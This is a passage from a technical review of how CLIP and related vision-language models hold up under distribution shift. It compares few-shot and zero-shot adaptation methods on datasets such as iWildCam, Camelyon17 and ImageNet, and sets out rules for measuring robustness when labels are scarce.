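Zero-shot CLIP has an effective robustness (ρ) of +8.5 points on iWildCam. Singh and colleagues' baseline for this dataset is

β(x) = expit( 0.850 · logit(x) − 0.496 )

At CLIP's ID accuracy of 9.7%, it predicts 8.4% on new cameras, and CLIP gets 16.8%. Yet CLIP still misidentifies about five in six animals there, when each species counts equally. MSN gets 40.0% after training on all the labels, so CLIP's relative robustness (τ) against that model is −23.2 points. (Singh and colleagues calculate τ against MSN's ViT-B/16 trained on the same amount of data, so it compares two different models here.)

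This ρ is too large to be explained by CLIP resisting the shift well, because a model that lost no accuracy at all would have a ρ of only 1.3 points at this ID accuracy. CLIP exceeds that limit because it does better on the OOD pictures than on the ID ones. It trained on neither set of cameras, so the OOD pictures are not a shift away from its training data, and they may show animals that it recognises more easily. Shi and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet as the only reference for CLIP applies here too.

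CLIP is still useful when labels are very scarce. With 1,370 labelled images, MSN gets 14.2% on new cameras, 2.6 points less than CLIP gets without any. With 12,973 images, MSN is 4.5 points ahead.

On Camelyon17, by contrast, ρ understates robustness. The baseline fits poorly (R² = 0.50) and is so flat that it predicts 66% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy. A classifier that guessed at random would therefore have a ρ of −16 points, even though it loses no accuracy under the shift. The flat baseline also explains zero-shot CLIP's ρ of −14.6 points. Singh and colleagues therefore advise prioritizing τ on this dataset, because τ does not depend on a baseline.

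Where the baseline is usable, the decline in ρ with labels extends beyond ImageNet. Calculated from Singh and colleagues' lines and the averages in the table, ρ falls from about 30 to 10 points on ImageNet and from 8.5 to less than 1 on iWildCam when CLIP's last layer is trained. But on iWildCam the labels also raise accuracy on new cameras by 2.3 points, so the classifier improves even though ρ falls.

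### Do the adaptation methods carry over?

Singh and colleagues also tested four methods meant to improve robustness. LP-FT fits the last layer before fine-tuning, WiSE-FT averages weights from before and after fine-tuning, and Model Soups averages the weights of several models fine-tuned with different settings. RobustViT, which they applied only to ImageNet, uses automatically generated outlines to train a vision transformer to rely on the object instead of its surroundings.

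Results with the full training set did not predict results with few labels. On ImageNet, Model Soups raised MSN's OOD accuracy by 4 to 5 points with few labels but lowered it by 10.6 points with the full training set. On Camelyon17, LP-FT, WiSE-FT and Model Soups made MSN 2 to 3 points worse with 7,500 images per class but improved it by 7 to 13 points with the full training set.

Only WiSE-FT applied to CLIP improved both ρ and τ on every dataset and with every amount of data:

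| Amount of training data | ImageNet, ρ / τ | iWildCam, ρ / τ | Camelyon17, ρ / τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | +29.9 / +39.2 | +6.9 / +7.8 | +6.6 / +9.6 |
| Middle | +29.2 / +34.0 | +7.8 / +10.6 | +7.6 / +7.5 |
| Largest small amount | +28.2 / +32.8 | +4.4 / +11.9 | +6.8 / +10.6 |
| Full | +22.2 / +16.4 | +4.0 / +4.8 | +2.9 / +14.2 |

(The paper's own table lists the first Camelyon17 pair under Model Soups, but Singh and colleagues' accuracies show that it belongs to WiSE-FT.)

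Weight averaging contributed less to these results than it seems. On ImageNet with few labels, WiSE-FT beats zero-shot CLIP by only 0.5 to 1 point of OOD accuracy, so zero-shot CLIP already had nearly all of WiSE-FT's large τ. On Camelyon17, Singh and colleagues chose the mixing weight α by ID accuracy, and the best value was 1, which keeps none of the zero-shot weights, so the "WiSE-FT" result there is ordinary fine-tuning that starts from CLIP's text-based classifier.

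On Camelyon17, averaging with α = 0.5 gave much lower OOD accuracy than α = 1, which involves no averaging (70.6% versus 94.3% with the full training set). Zero-shot CLIP was near chance on this dataset, so it added nothing useful to the average. The best evidence that averaging helps outside ImageNet therefore comes from iWildCam, where Singh and colleagues used α = 0.5 and zero-shot CLIP was weak but well above chance.

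### Fine-tuned CLIP and vision-only models

*Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about CLIP. It compared CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a vision-only ViT-B/32 on iWildCam and on FMoW, a set of satellite images. Both models were fine-tuned on 3% to 100% of the training data. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy for FMoW and macro F1 for iWildCam. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species, then averages over species.

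| Training data used | FMoW, vision-only, ID → OOD | FMoW, CLIP, ID → OOD | iWildCam, vision-only, ID → OOD | iWildCam, CLIP, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 → 1.6 | 16.3 → 17.8 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 4.1 → 6.6 |
| 3% | 28.0 → 24.3 | 40.4 → 37.9 | 16.0 → 9.7 | 25.0 → 18.2 |
| 10% | 41.8 → 37.6 | 48.2 → 45.2 | 25.5 → 13.5 | 35.5 → 22.1 |
| 50% | 51.7 → 46.1 | 57.8 → 53.1 | 37.8 → 19.7 | 38.7 → 25.4 |
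| 100% | 55.0 → 49.2 | 60.9 → 55.6 | 38.5 → 19.9 | 42.6 → 25.4 |

Fine-tuned CLIP led on both test sets at every training size, and its lead on FMoW was largest with little training data. Zero-shot CLIP again performed poorly and scored higher on the OOD images than on the ID ones.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues did not fit a baseline, but models with similar ID scores can be compared directly. On iWildCam, CLIP trained on half the data has nearly the same ID score as the vision-only model trained on all of it, but scores 5.5 points higher on new cameras. On FMoW's satellite images, CLIP's advantage at equal ID accuracy is only one or two points, so most of its lead there comes from being a better classifier in general.

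Singh and colleagues were less impressed with CLIP because their tests differed from those of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues. Singh and colleagues mainly compared frozen encoders, whereas Vogt-Lowell and colleagues got their best results from fine-tuning. When Vogt-Lowell and colleagues froze the encoders, CLIP did worse than the vision-only model on iWildCam's ID pictures with 3% and 10% of the data, though it still did better on pictures from new cameras. Singh and colleagues also used Camelyon17, where CLIP did badly, instead of FMoW.

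The result also depends on which model CLIP is compared with. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues do not state what data their vision-only model was pre-trained on. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP with strong self-supervised models, and CLIP's lead mostly disappeared when they fine-tuned those models too. The table gives accuracy on iWildCam's new cameras by number of training images. The CLIP rows are averages of two runs.

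| Model and method | 1,370 | 12,973 | 25,931 | 129,809 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, LP-FT | 14.5% | 23.9% | 29.7% | 39.8% |
| DINO, LP-FT | 18.4% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 42.7% |
| CLIP, LP-FT | 19.9% | 23.9% | 29.8% | 33.9% |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 22.9% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 44.9% |

The choice of fine-tuning method matters about as much as the choice to use CLIP. When all three models are fine-tuned with LP-FT, CLIP leads only with the smallest training set, and it is 8.8 points behind DINO with all the data. With WiSE-FT, CLIP beats both other models at every training set size.

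Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also chose each model's learning rate by its OOD score, which requires labelled pictures from the new cameras. Singh and colleagues generally used ID scores. OOD selection favours models whose OOD accuracy varies a lot between settings, so it may have exaggerated the differences.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also tested stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from the last ten passes through the training data. Unlike WiSE-FT, it does not mix in the zero-shot model. With all the data, it raised CLIP's OOD accuracy on FMoW from 55.6% to 58.0%, but ID accuracy rose by even more, so the model became more accurate overall without becoming more robust.

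### Does varied pre-training help on a new task?

Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet follow a higher line on iWildCam than networks trained from random weights. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) investigated which property of the pre-training data causes this. They changed one property at a time, fine-tuned many networks on all of iWildCam, and compared the resulting lines.

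The number of images had the largest effect. Pre-training on 5,000 images gave no more robustness than none, but 25,000 already helped noticeably, even though that is only about a fifth of the number of images used for fine-tuning. Other changes mattered less:

- Merging ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 232 broader ones lowered the line only slightly. Even five categories were better than no pre-training.
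- Pre-training on ImageNet's objects gave about the same line as pre-training on its animals, although the final task was to identify animals.
- With the total fixed, four times as many categories had the same effect as four times as many images per category.
- iNaturalist's wildlife photographs were no better than ImageNet's pictures.
- Abstract fractal images helped much less than photographs. Images from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, matched photographs at 150,000 images but fell slightly behind at one million.

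Fine-tuned CLIP models, including OpenAI's and two trained on 15 million pairs from YFCC and LAION, lay on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet. Changing CLIP's data source only moved a model along the line.

This may still be consistent with Fang and colleagues, who attributed CLIP's robustness to the source of its images. They studied models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 130,000 images from the target task. Such fine-tuning may remove most differences between pre-trained models, much as full supervision on ImageNet brings different encoders close to the ImageNetV2 baseline.

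The common line for pre-trained networks is harder to reconcile with the 5.5-point advantage that Vogt-Lowell and colleagues found for CLIP on iWildCam, since both groups measured macro F1 after fine-tuning. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' vision-only model may have been below that line, or the selection by OOD score may have favoured CLIP. Ramanujan and colleagues tested many more networks, though they call their CLIP experiments preliminary.

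iWildCam itself may be unusual. On FMoW, pre-training did not produce a separate line, and on DomainNet it did so only for certain pairs of styles. Ramanujan and colleagues do not know what distinguishes the shifts on which pre-training helps.

### Noise, blur and written words

The results above all concern natural shifts, but CLIP's advantage may not extend to synthetic ones. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet-trained networks of the same types on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. The comparison also includes Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in ImageNet pictures with those of paintings.

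| Encoder | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.1% | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, zero-shot | 59.9% | 26.7% | 12.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 78.7% | 50.8% | 30.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, zero-shot | 63.4% | 40.3% | 17.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 60.1% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, zero-shot | 68.4% | 43.9% | 25.8% |

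CLIP is less accurate in every pair. Wang and colleagues describe this as a significant drop in robustness, but CLIP is also 15 to 16 points less accurate on undamaged pictures. They found its effective robustness comparable to that of the ImageNet models. So zero-shot CLIP has no special weakness on ImageNet-C, but it also lacks the large advantage it has on drawings and new photographs.

The gap varies around the average, depending on the kind of damage. The two ViT-B/16 models differ by 22 points on elastic distortion, which bends the picture, but by only 8 on changes in contrast. CLIP's ViT-B/32 even does better than its ImageNet-trained counterpart on pictures with artificial snow.

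Familiarity cannot fully explain the pattern, because the web has many noisy and blurred pictures, yet zero-shot CLIP had no advantage on ImageNet-C.

Text in an image can mislead CLIP, a weakness that ordinary classifiers lack. When Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong category at eight places on each ImageNet picture, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.1% for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and from 68.4% to 45.6% for CLIP's ViT-B/16. CLIP chose the written category for 25% of the pictures, while the ImageNet-trained model chose it for 0.02%. Learning from captions probably taught CLIP to treat written words as evidence of what a picture shows. This helps with shop signs but is a risk wherever labels or captions appear in the image.

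### Robustness in specialised domains

The kinds of image damage that matter depend on the application. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read a description of each application and choose suitable image alterations, such as clouds for satellite images. The study tested zero-shot CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN in six domains, including medicine, manufacturing and driving. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least, but SigLIP did better than CLIP in some domains.

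One of their measures needs no labels. The label flip probability is the share of alterations that change a model's answer:

flip probability of picture x = average over alterations c of [ f(c(x)) ≠ f(x) ]

The bracket is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. Flip probability is convenient for a hospital or factory without labelled test data, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture has a flip probability of zero.

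Their domains are also easier than they sound. The medical task is to distinguish types of scan, such as dental X-rays and mammograms, and the manufacturing task is to name an object rather than find its defects. A model could do well on both and still fail at diagnosis or quality control, much as zero-shot CLIP fails on Camelyon17.

Newer models that answer questions about pictures are also fragile. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, on pictures with 133 alterations of varying kind and strength. On a test of visual questions, mild glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across nine of the models, while a strong change in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. The most harmful changes included elastic distortion, which was also among the worst for CLIP, and enlarging pictures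 through resampling, which lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

Saxena and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by guessing from the text, so they also ran each model without the picture. On the visual questions, removing the picture lowered scores by 44 to 51 points. The largest losses from altered pictures were therefore more than half of what the models gain from seeing the picture. The study cannot show whether these models are more or less robust than ordinary trained classifiers, because it did not include any.

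### Labelled examples in the prompt

A multimodal language model can also use labelled images placed in its prompt, without any training. This is called in-context learning. For example, in *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023), the prompt for Camelyon17 contained one normal and one tumour image with their labels, followed by a third image to classify. The model's weights stay fixed, so this method cannot distort features or make the model forget what it learned in pre-training.

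Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, tested it on four medical datasets, mainly with Google's Gemini. The labelled examples came from other hospitals or sources than the test picture. They compared three ways of choosing an example:

1. Pick one at random.
2. Pick the one most similar to the test picture, according to a CLIP encoder's features.
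3. Do the same after fine-tuning the encoder on the labelled source data, so that images of the same category have similar features whichever source they come from.

The table shows accuracy with only one example in the prompt, rather than one per class as in the rest of the few-shot results.

| Dataset | No example | Random | Most similar | Most similar, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
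| Camelyon17 | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| HAM10000 (skin disease) | 32.6% | 25.7% | 28.7% | 40.9% |
| NIH-Chest (chest X-rays) | 13.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| COVID (types of pneumonia) | 52.8% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 54.2% |

A random example made no difference on Camelyon17 and lowered accuracy on the other three datasets. Similar examples helped only on Camelyon17, unless the encoder that chose them had been fine-tuned first. Seven examples chosen by the fine-tuned encoder raised accuracy above the no-example score by 34.2 points on Camelyon17 and 16.9 points on HAM10000. Adding more random examples made results worse.

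These gains relied on far more than seven labels, however, because the encoder that chose the examples had been trained on the labelled source data. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on that data and used it directly as a classifier. Without Gemini, it gained 32.4 points on Camelyon17 and 12.3 on HAM10000. Adding Gemini improved on this by 1.4 and 4.4 points. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because they reported the best of its results with one to seven examples.

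It is also unclear how much Gemini learned from the example pictures. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) found that open models relied mainly on the text in the prompt and that the images had little influence. When the examples were chosen for their similarity to the test picture, the models did no better than a majority vote among the examples' labels. Zhou and colleagues did not test such a vote, so Gemini may have done little more than repeat the labels that the fine-tuned encoder had found for it.

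Zhou and colleagues also tried 50 different examples with each of 77 Camelyon17 pictures. Gemini classified 44 pictures correctly without an example, and for up to 73 at least one of the 50 examples led to the right answer. They take this as a possible gain of about 40 points from better example selection. The experiment doesn't establish that gain, because there are only two possible answers, and a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 50 attempts on every picture.

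The main tests used only 450 pictures per dataset, so sampling error alone is about two points either way. The models tested (Gemini, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus) are also several generations old, so their accuracies are a poor guide to current models. Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure how accuracy differs between familiar and unfamiliar sources for the same prompt, which is needed to estimate effective robustness. Their results show that labelled examples can help or hurt on unfamiliar medical images, but not whether putting examples in a prompt preserves robustness better than training on them.

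## How should robustness be tested when labels are scarce?

The measured robustness of a few-shot classifier depends on which labelled images researchers happened to draw, how they chose the settings and how many pictures they tested. Each of these can shift the result by several points, about as much as zero-shot CLIP's whole advantage on ImageNetV2. A sound test therefore follows six rules:

1. Report ID and OOD accuracy together with effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ).
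2. Test the whole range from zero labels to the full training set.
3. Repeat every few-shot test with several random draws of labelled images.
4. Fit the baseline to models in the same accuracy range and state how well it fits.
5. Count all the labels used, including those that guided the choice of settings.
6. Give the sampling error of the test sets.

### Four numbers at every number of shots

Neither effective robustness (ρ) nor relative robustness (τ) is enough alone, because random guessing can raise ρ and any general improvement in accuracy can raise τ. Publishing accuracy on both the reference and shifted test sets lets readers recalculate ρ with a different baseline or reference test set.

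The ranking of methods changes with the number of shots. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared few-shot methods on nine datasets with five image-text encoders. The table shows average ID accuracy. CLAP is the probe by Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues that starts from the text vectors and has a penalty for moving away from them. LP++ is another probe that uses the text vectors. GDA adds scores from image statistics to the zero-shot scores, and its three rows differ only in the weight given to the image scores.

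| Method | 1 image per class | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| CLAP | 69.0% | 71.5% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| LP++ | 66.6% | 70.3% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GDA, fixed weight | 64.8% | 57.8% | 69.0% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| GDA, weight from the few labelled images | 64.8% | 64.6% | 70.8% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| GDA, weight from a separate validation set | 64.8% | 70.2% | 73.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |

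GDA with a fixed weight ties with LP++ at 16 images per class, but at two images per class it is 7 points worse than using no labels at all. Someone with only two images per class could easily choose it if they relied on the 16-shot results.

Accuracy on shifted test sets needs the same treatment, instead of the usual single test with 16 images per class.

### Variation between draws of examples

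A few-shot classifier trained on unusual pictures can be much worse than one trained on typical ones. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, call this the "sampling lottery". When they fine-tuned a small DINOv2 model on one image per class from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the 95% range of accuracy ran from below 50% to above 80%.

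*LP++* (Huang, Shakeri and colleagues, 2024) repeated its tests with ten draws of the labelled images on each of 11 datasets. The standard deviation of CoOp's accuracy between draws averaged 3.1 points with one image per class and 0.55 with 16. At that spread, the 95% interval for a mean over three draws is about ±7.7 points with one image per class and ±1.4 with 16. With ten draws, it narrows to ±2.2 and ±0.4. CoOp's average lead over zero-shot CLIP with one image per class was only 0.7 points, so ten draws would be too few to confirm it on a typical dataset.

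Three random draws of the training images are common in this field and may be enough for 16 images per class, but not for one or two. Every method should also use the same draws, as in Li and colleagues' comparison, because much of the variation between draws then cancels when one method's accuracy is subtracted from another's.

Many published differences between methods may be smaller than this noise. Luo and colleagues drew 600 small classification tasks from each of ten datasets and compared eight ways of fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder. Their average accuracies ranged from 81.0% to 82.3%, each with an uncertainty of about one point. A linear probe was clearly worse, at 77.2%.

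### The baseline

The baseline for a few-shot classifier should include standard models trained on equally few labels, to avoid extrapolation. Singh and colleagues built their baseline this way and left out CLIP because it is unclear which datasets count as in-distribution for CLIP.

They also reported the baseline's mean absolute error alongside R². The error is more useful because, like ρ, it is in percentage points. If standard models fall three points from the line on average, a ρ of two points is unremarkable, however high R² is. When the fit is as poor as it is on Camelyon17, it is better to rely on τ.

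### Hidden labels

Someone who uses a zero-shot model because they have no labels also has no labels for choosing between models, captions or training settings. The validation sets that guided CLIP's development often had thousands of images, which Radford and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for true zero-shot use.

Few-shot studies often use many more labels to choose settings than to train. Singh and colleagues trained models on as few as 1,000 ImageNet images but tuned them on the 50,000 validation images. They used 1,370 training and 7,314 validation images for iWildCam, and 3,000 training and 33,560 validation images for Camelyon17. They also measured ID accuracy on the same validation images, so tuning may have raised that accuracy slightly and lowered ρ.

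Wang and colleagues likewise used a validation set to choose GDA's weight from values between 0.0001 and 100. In the table above, tuning the weight instead of fixing it makes GDA 12.4 points more accurate with two images per class, but only 0.3 points more accurate with 16. Uncounted validation labels therefore distort results most in the tests that claim to use the fewest labels.

*LAMP* (2026) measured how the size of the validation set affects accuracy. Its method corrects CLIP's predictions using several layers of the encoder. On EuroSAT with four training images per class, the method improved accuracy by 5.3 and 6.7 points for two encoders when its settings came from the full validation set of 540 images per class. With one validation image per class, the selection procedure rejected the layer corrections in 19 of 20 trials, so nearly all of the gain disappeared.

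Fixing the settings in advance can also lower accuracy under distribution shift. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested several methods without a validation set, using the same settings for every dataset and encoder. The table compares their 16-shot results for ViT-B/16 with the scores that Wang and colleagues list for the same methods. The scores from Wang and colleagues probably depend on tuning, since Li and colleagues note that Tip-Adapter's two settings were originally chosen on the test set.

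| Method | ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, fixed settings | Four shifted sets, Wang and colleagues | Four shifted sets, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip-Adapter | 70.5% | 53.8% | 60.1% | 41.6% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 73.7% | 51.7% | 60.2% | 35.6% |

With fixed settings, both methods fall far below the zero-shot classifier, which averages 57.2% on the shifted sets. With the same settings and CLIP's ResNet-50, Tip-Adapter-F beat the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet and under shift, so the settings worked for one encoder but did not transfer to the other. Settings can also fail to transfer between datasets. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues used the best settings for one dataset on another, some methods did up to 21% worse than a plain probe that starts from the text vectors.

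The problem also affects specialised models. *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025) tested medical image-text models under the conditions a hospital would face, with no validation set and unequal numbers of examples per disease. Existing methods lost accuracy under these conditions and were sometimes worse than zero-shot classification.

### Choosing settings without extra labels

Some newer methods avoid the problem by calculating their settings from the training images, as CLAP does with the strength of its penalty. LP++ learns how much to rely on the text. With v for the picture's features, tₖ for the text vector of category k, and wₖ and αₖ for learned values, its score is

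score of category k = v · (wₖ + αₖ tₖ)

The method calculates its training step sizes from a bound on the curvature of the loss, so it doesn't require a learning-rate search.

*Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) uses the same settings for all 11 datasets and every number of shots. This avoids tuning on each dataset, but fixed settings can still depend on labels that the shot count leaves out, unless their designers chose them on other data.

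Another option is to reuse the training images through leave-one-out selection, which classifies each labelled image using the others and keeps the setting that gets the most images right. Li and colleagues used this to choose how to mix a category's average image features with its text vector. Their accuracy was within 0.9 points of what they got by choosing the mixture on the test set.

Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found cross-validation unreliable with so few images. The two results are compatible, because Luo and colleagues had to choose two learning rates and a training length, not just one number as Li and colleagues did. The best values varied widely even between draws from the same dataset. In ten one-shot draws from EuroSAT, for example, the best encoder learning rate varied 25-fold.

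Luo and colleagues recommend training a model with several settings and averaging the class scores from the resulting models. On EuroSAT, nine settings gave accuracies between 42.5% and 71.0%, and predictions from the averaged scores reached 70.2%. This requires nine times as much training but no labels. It also penalises methods that work only with carefully chosen settings, which is appropriate if users cannot tune those settings.

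*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) instead uses retrieved images as the missing validation set and aims for high accuracy on both ID and OOD images. It also tries validating on one of the four shifted ImageNet sets, which leaves only the other three for a fair test.

Researchers who use validation labels should count them as shots. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared methods with eight labelled images per class in total. FLYP, which fine-tunes both encoders, used four for training and four for validation, while CLAP trained on all eight. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost equal (71.5% for FLYP and 71.8% for CLAP), but FLYP averaged 61.0% on the shifted sets and CLAP 59.2%. Using half of the labels for validation can therefore be worthwhile. Such results are clearer when separated by label use, as *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* does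 with its "few-shot validation" and "validation-free" settings.

### How many test pictures are enough?

Even with a fixed classifier, measured accuracy varies with the choice of test pictures. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent pictures, the 95% interval is about

± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 70% accuracy, this is ±4.0 points for 500 pictures and ±0.9 for 10,000, the size of ImageNetV2.

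The error in ρ is larger because it also includes the error in ID accuracy. Near 76% on ImageNet, an error of one point in ID accuracy changes the predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy by about 1.17 points. With only 500 images in each test set, zero-shot CLIP's ρ of 5.9 points would have a 95% interval of ±5.9 points, so a repeat of the test would detect the advantage only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,000 images in each set. With the actual 50,000 ImageNet and 10,000 ImageNetV2 images, the interval is ±1.0 point, plus any error in the baseline.

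Testing two classifiers on the same pictures makes comparisons more precise. Let b be the share of pictures that only the first classifier gets right, and c the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its 95% interval is

± 1.96 · √( [ b + c − (b − c)² ] / n )

Suppose two models are tested on the same 500 pictures, and only the first is right on 11% of them and only the second on 5%. Their accuracies then differ by 6 ± 3.5 points. Testing each model on a separate set of 500 pictures would widen the margin to about ±5.7 points. Researchers should therefore publish each model's answer for every picture as well as its accuracy, so that others can calculate these percentages.

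These formulas assume that the images are independent. A thousand frames from ten wildlife cameras contain much less information about new cameras than a thousand frames from a thousand cameras. The same applies to averages over datasets. Li and colleagues calculated their uncertainty intervals by resampling whole datasets, and note that treating their 4,800 test combinations as independent would have made the intervals about ten times too narrow.

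### Estimating OOD accuracy without OOD labels

Unlabelled pictures from a new source are often easy to get. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use them. When the ID and OOD accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other usually lie on almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can find the line without them:

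1. Run several networks on labelled ID test pictures and unlabelled OOD pictures.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate the share of pictures on which they give the same answer, separately for the two sets.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation.
4. Estimate each network's OOD accuracy as Φ( a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b ).

For ImageNetV2, Baek and colleagues obtained a = 0.972 and b = −0.274 from 50 ImageNet models. With these values, a network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet has an estimated accuracy of 64.9% on ImageNetV2. The line fitted with labels gives 62.9%, so the estimate is 2 percentage points too high.

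A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often the network being tested agrees with the others on the OOD pictures, and needs at least three networks. The table shows ALine-D's average error in percentage points next to that of ATC, a method based on the network's confidence.

| OOD pictures | R² of the agreement line | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
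| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

An advantage of the agreement method is that users can tell the estimate is unreliable if the agreement rates do not lie on a line, as on iWildCam and Camelyon17. But the estimate can be wrong even when they do. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement rates lie almost perfectly on a line, but that line's slope is 0.84 and the accuracy line's is 0.77, so the estimates are almost 4 points off.

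The method also depends on how the networks differ from each other. The accuracy and agreement lines did not match for older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. For few-shot users, the easiest way to get suitable variety is to vary the probe. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the lines match for linear probes on CLIP that started from different random weights, on test sets including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and three WILDS datasets. Probes that all start from the same text vectors may be too similar for the method to work.

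A more basic limitation is that step 4 places every network on the common line, which assumes that ρ is zero. For zero-shot CLIP, which scores 76.2% on ImageNet, the ImageNetV2 line above gives an estimate of 66.2%, but the model's actual accuracy is 70.1%. ALine-D's estimates can depart from the line, but its derivation assumes that accuracies lie on it. Agreement can therefore indicate that an ordinary classifier will do badly on new pictures, but not whether a zero-shot model has an advantage on them. The method also requires labelled ID pictures that the networks did not train on, which few-shot users must take from a small supply.

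### Choosing a classifier with 16 labelled images per class

Suppose a shop wants to sort pictures of 100 kinds of product. It has 16 labelled studio photographs of each kind, 1,600 in total, but about 80% of the pictures it needs to sort will be phone photographs taken by customers.

Zero-shot accuracy should be measured first. It requires no training, so all 1,600 photographs can be used for testing, as long as nobody used them to choose the captions. At 70% accuracy, the 95% interval is ±2.2 points. For a fair baseline, the zero-shot model should average over several caption templates.

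Zero-shot accuracy indicates how much labels could help. In Li and colleagues' 16-shot tests with ViT-B/16, LP++ raised accuracy only from 88.7% to 89.9% on pictures of food, which zero-shot CLIP already classified well. On the satellite images in EuroSAT, it raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.5%.

If zero-shot accuracy is close to chance, the shop should train a probe or fine-tune, and should also try encoders trained without text. Starting the probe from random weights makes sense because there is no useful text classifier to preserve. Rare category names are a sign that the text encoder may not help. Luo and colleagues found that on fungi and plant diseases, adapting only CLIP's image encoder could work better than also using its text encoder.

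If zero-shot accuracy is reasonable, a combination such as CLAP or LP++ is the better candidate. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues report these 16-shot ImageNet results for ViT-B/16:

| Classifier | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.7% | 57.2% |
| Probe, random start | 63.0% | 40.4% |
| Probe, text start | 69.7% | 53.7% |
| CLAP | 73.4% | 60.0% |

CLAP is more accurate both with and without distribution shift, but under shift it only slightly outperforms a zero-shot classifier with averaged templates, which reaches 59.4% in Wortsman and colleagues' tests. The shop can expect a clear gain on studio photographs but should not count on one for phone photographs.

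To check the first part, it can train CLAP on 12 images per class and test it on the other four, then repeat this with a different four held out each time until it has tested on all 1,600 images. This slightly underestimates the accuracy of a classifier trained on all 16 images per class. Suppose CLAP gets 76% and the zero-shot classifier gets 70%.

The second part requires labelled phone photographs. Suppose the shop labels 500 and finds that the zero-shot classifier gets 62% right and CLAP 60%. If each is right on some pictures that the other gets wrong (9% and 7% of the total), the difference is −2 ± 3.5 points. With 80% phone photographs, the expected change from switching to CLAP is

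0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4 points

The zero-shot classifier is slightly ahead, but the test is too imprecise to show which classifier is better. If the true difference on phone photographs were zero, CLAP would be better by 1.2 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 1,500 labelled phone photographs. If that is too expensive, the shop could use CLAP for studio photographs and the zero-shot classifier for phone photographs, provided it can tell the two kinds apart.
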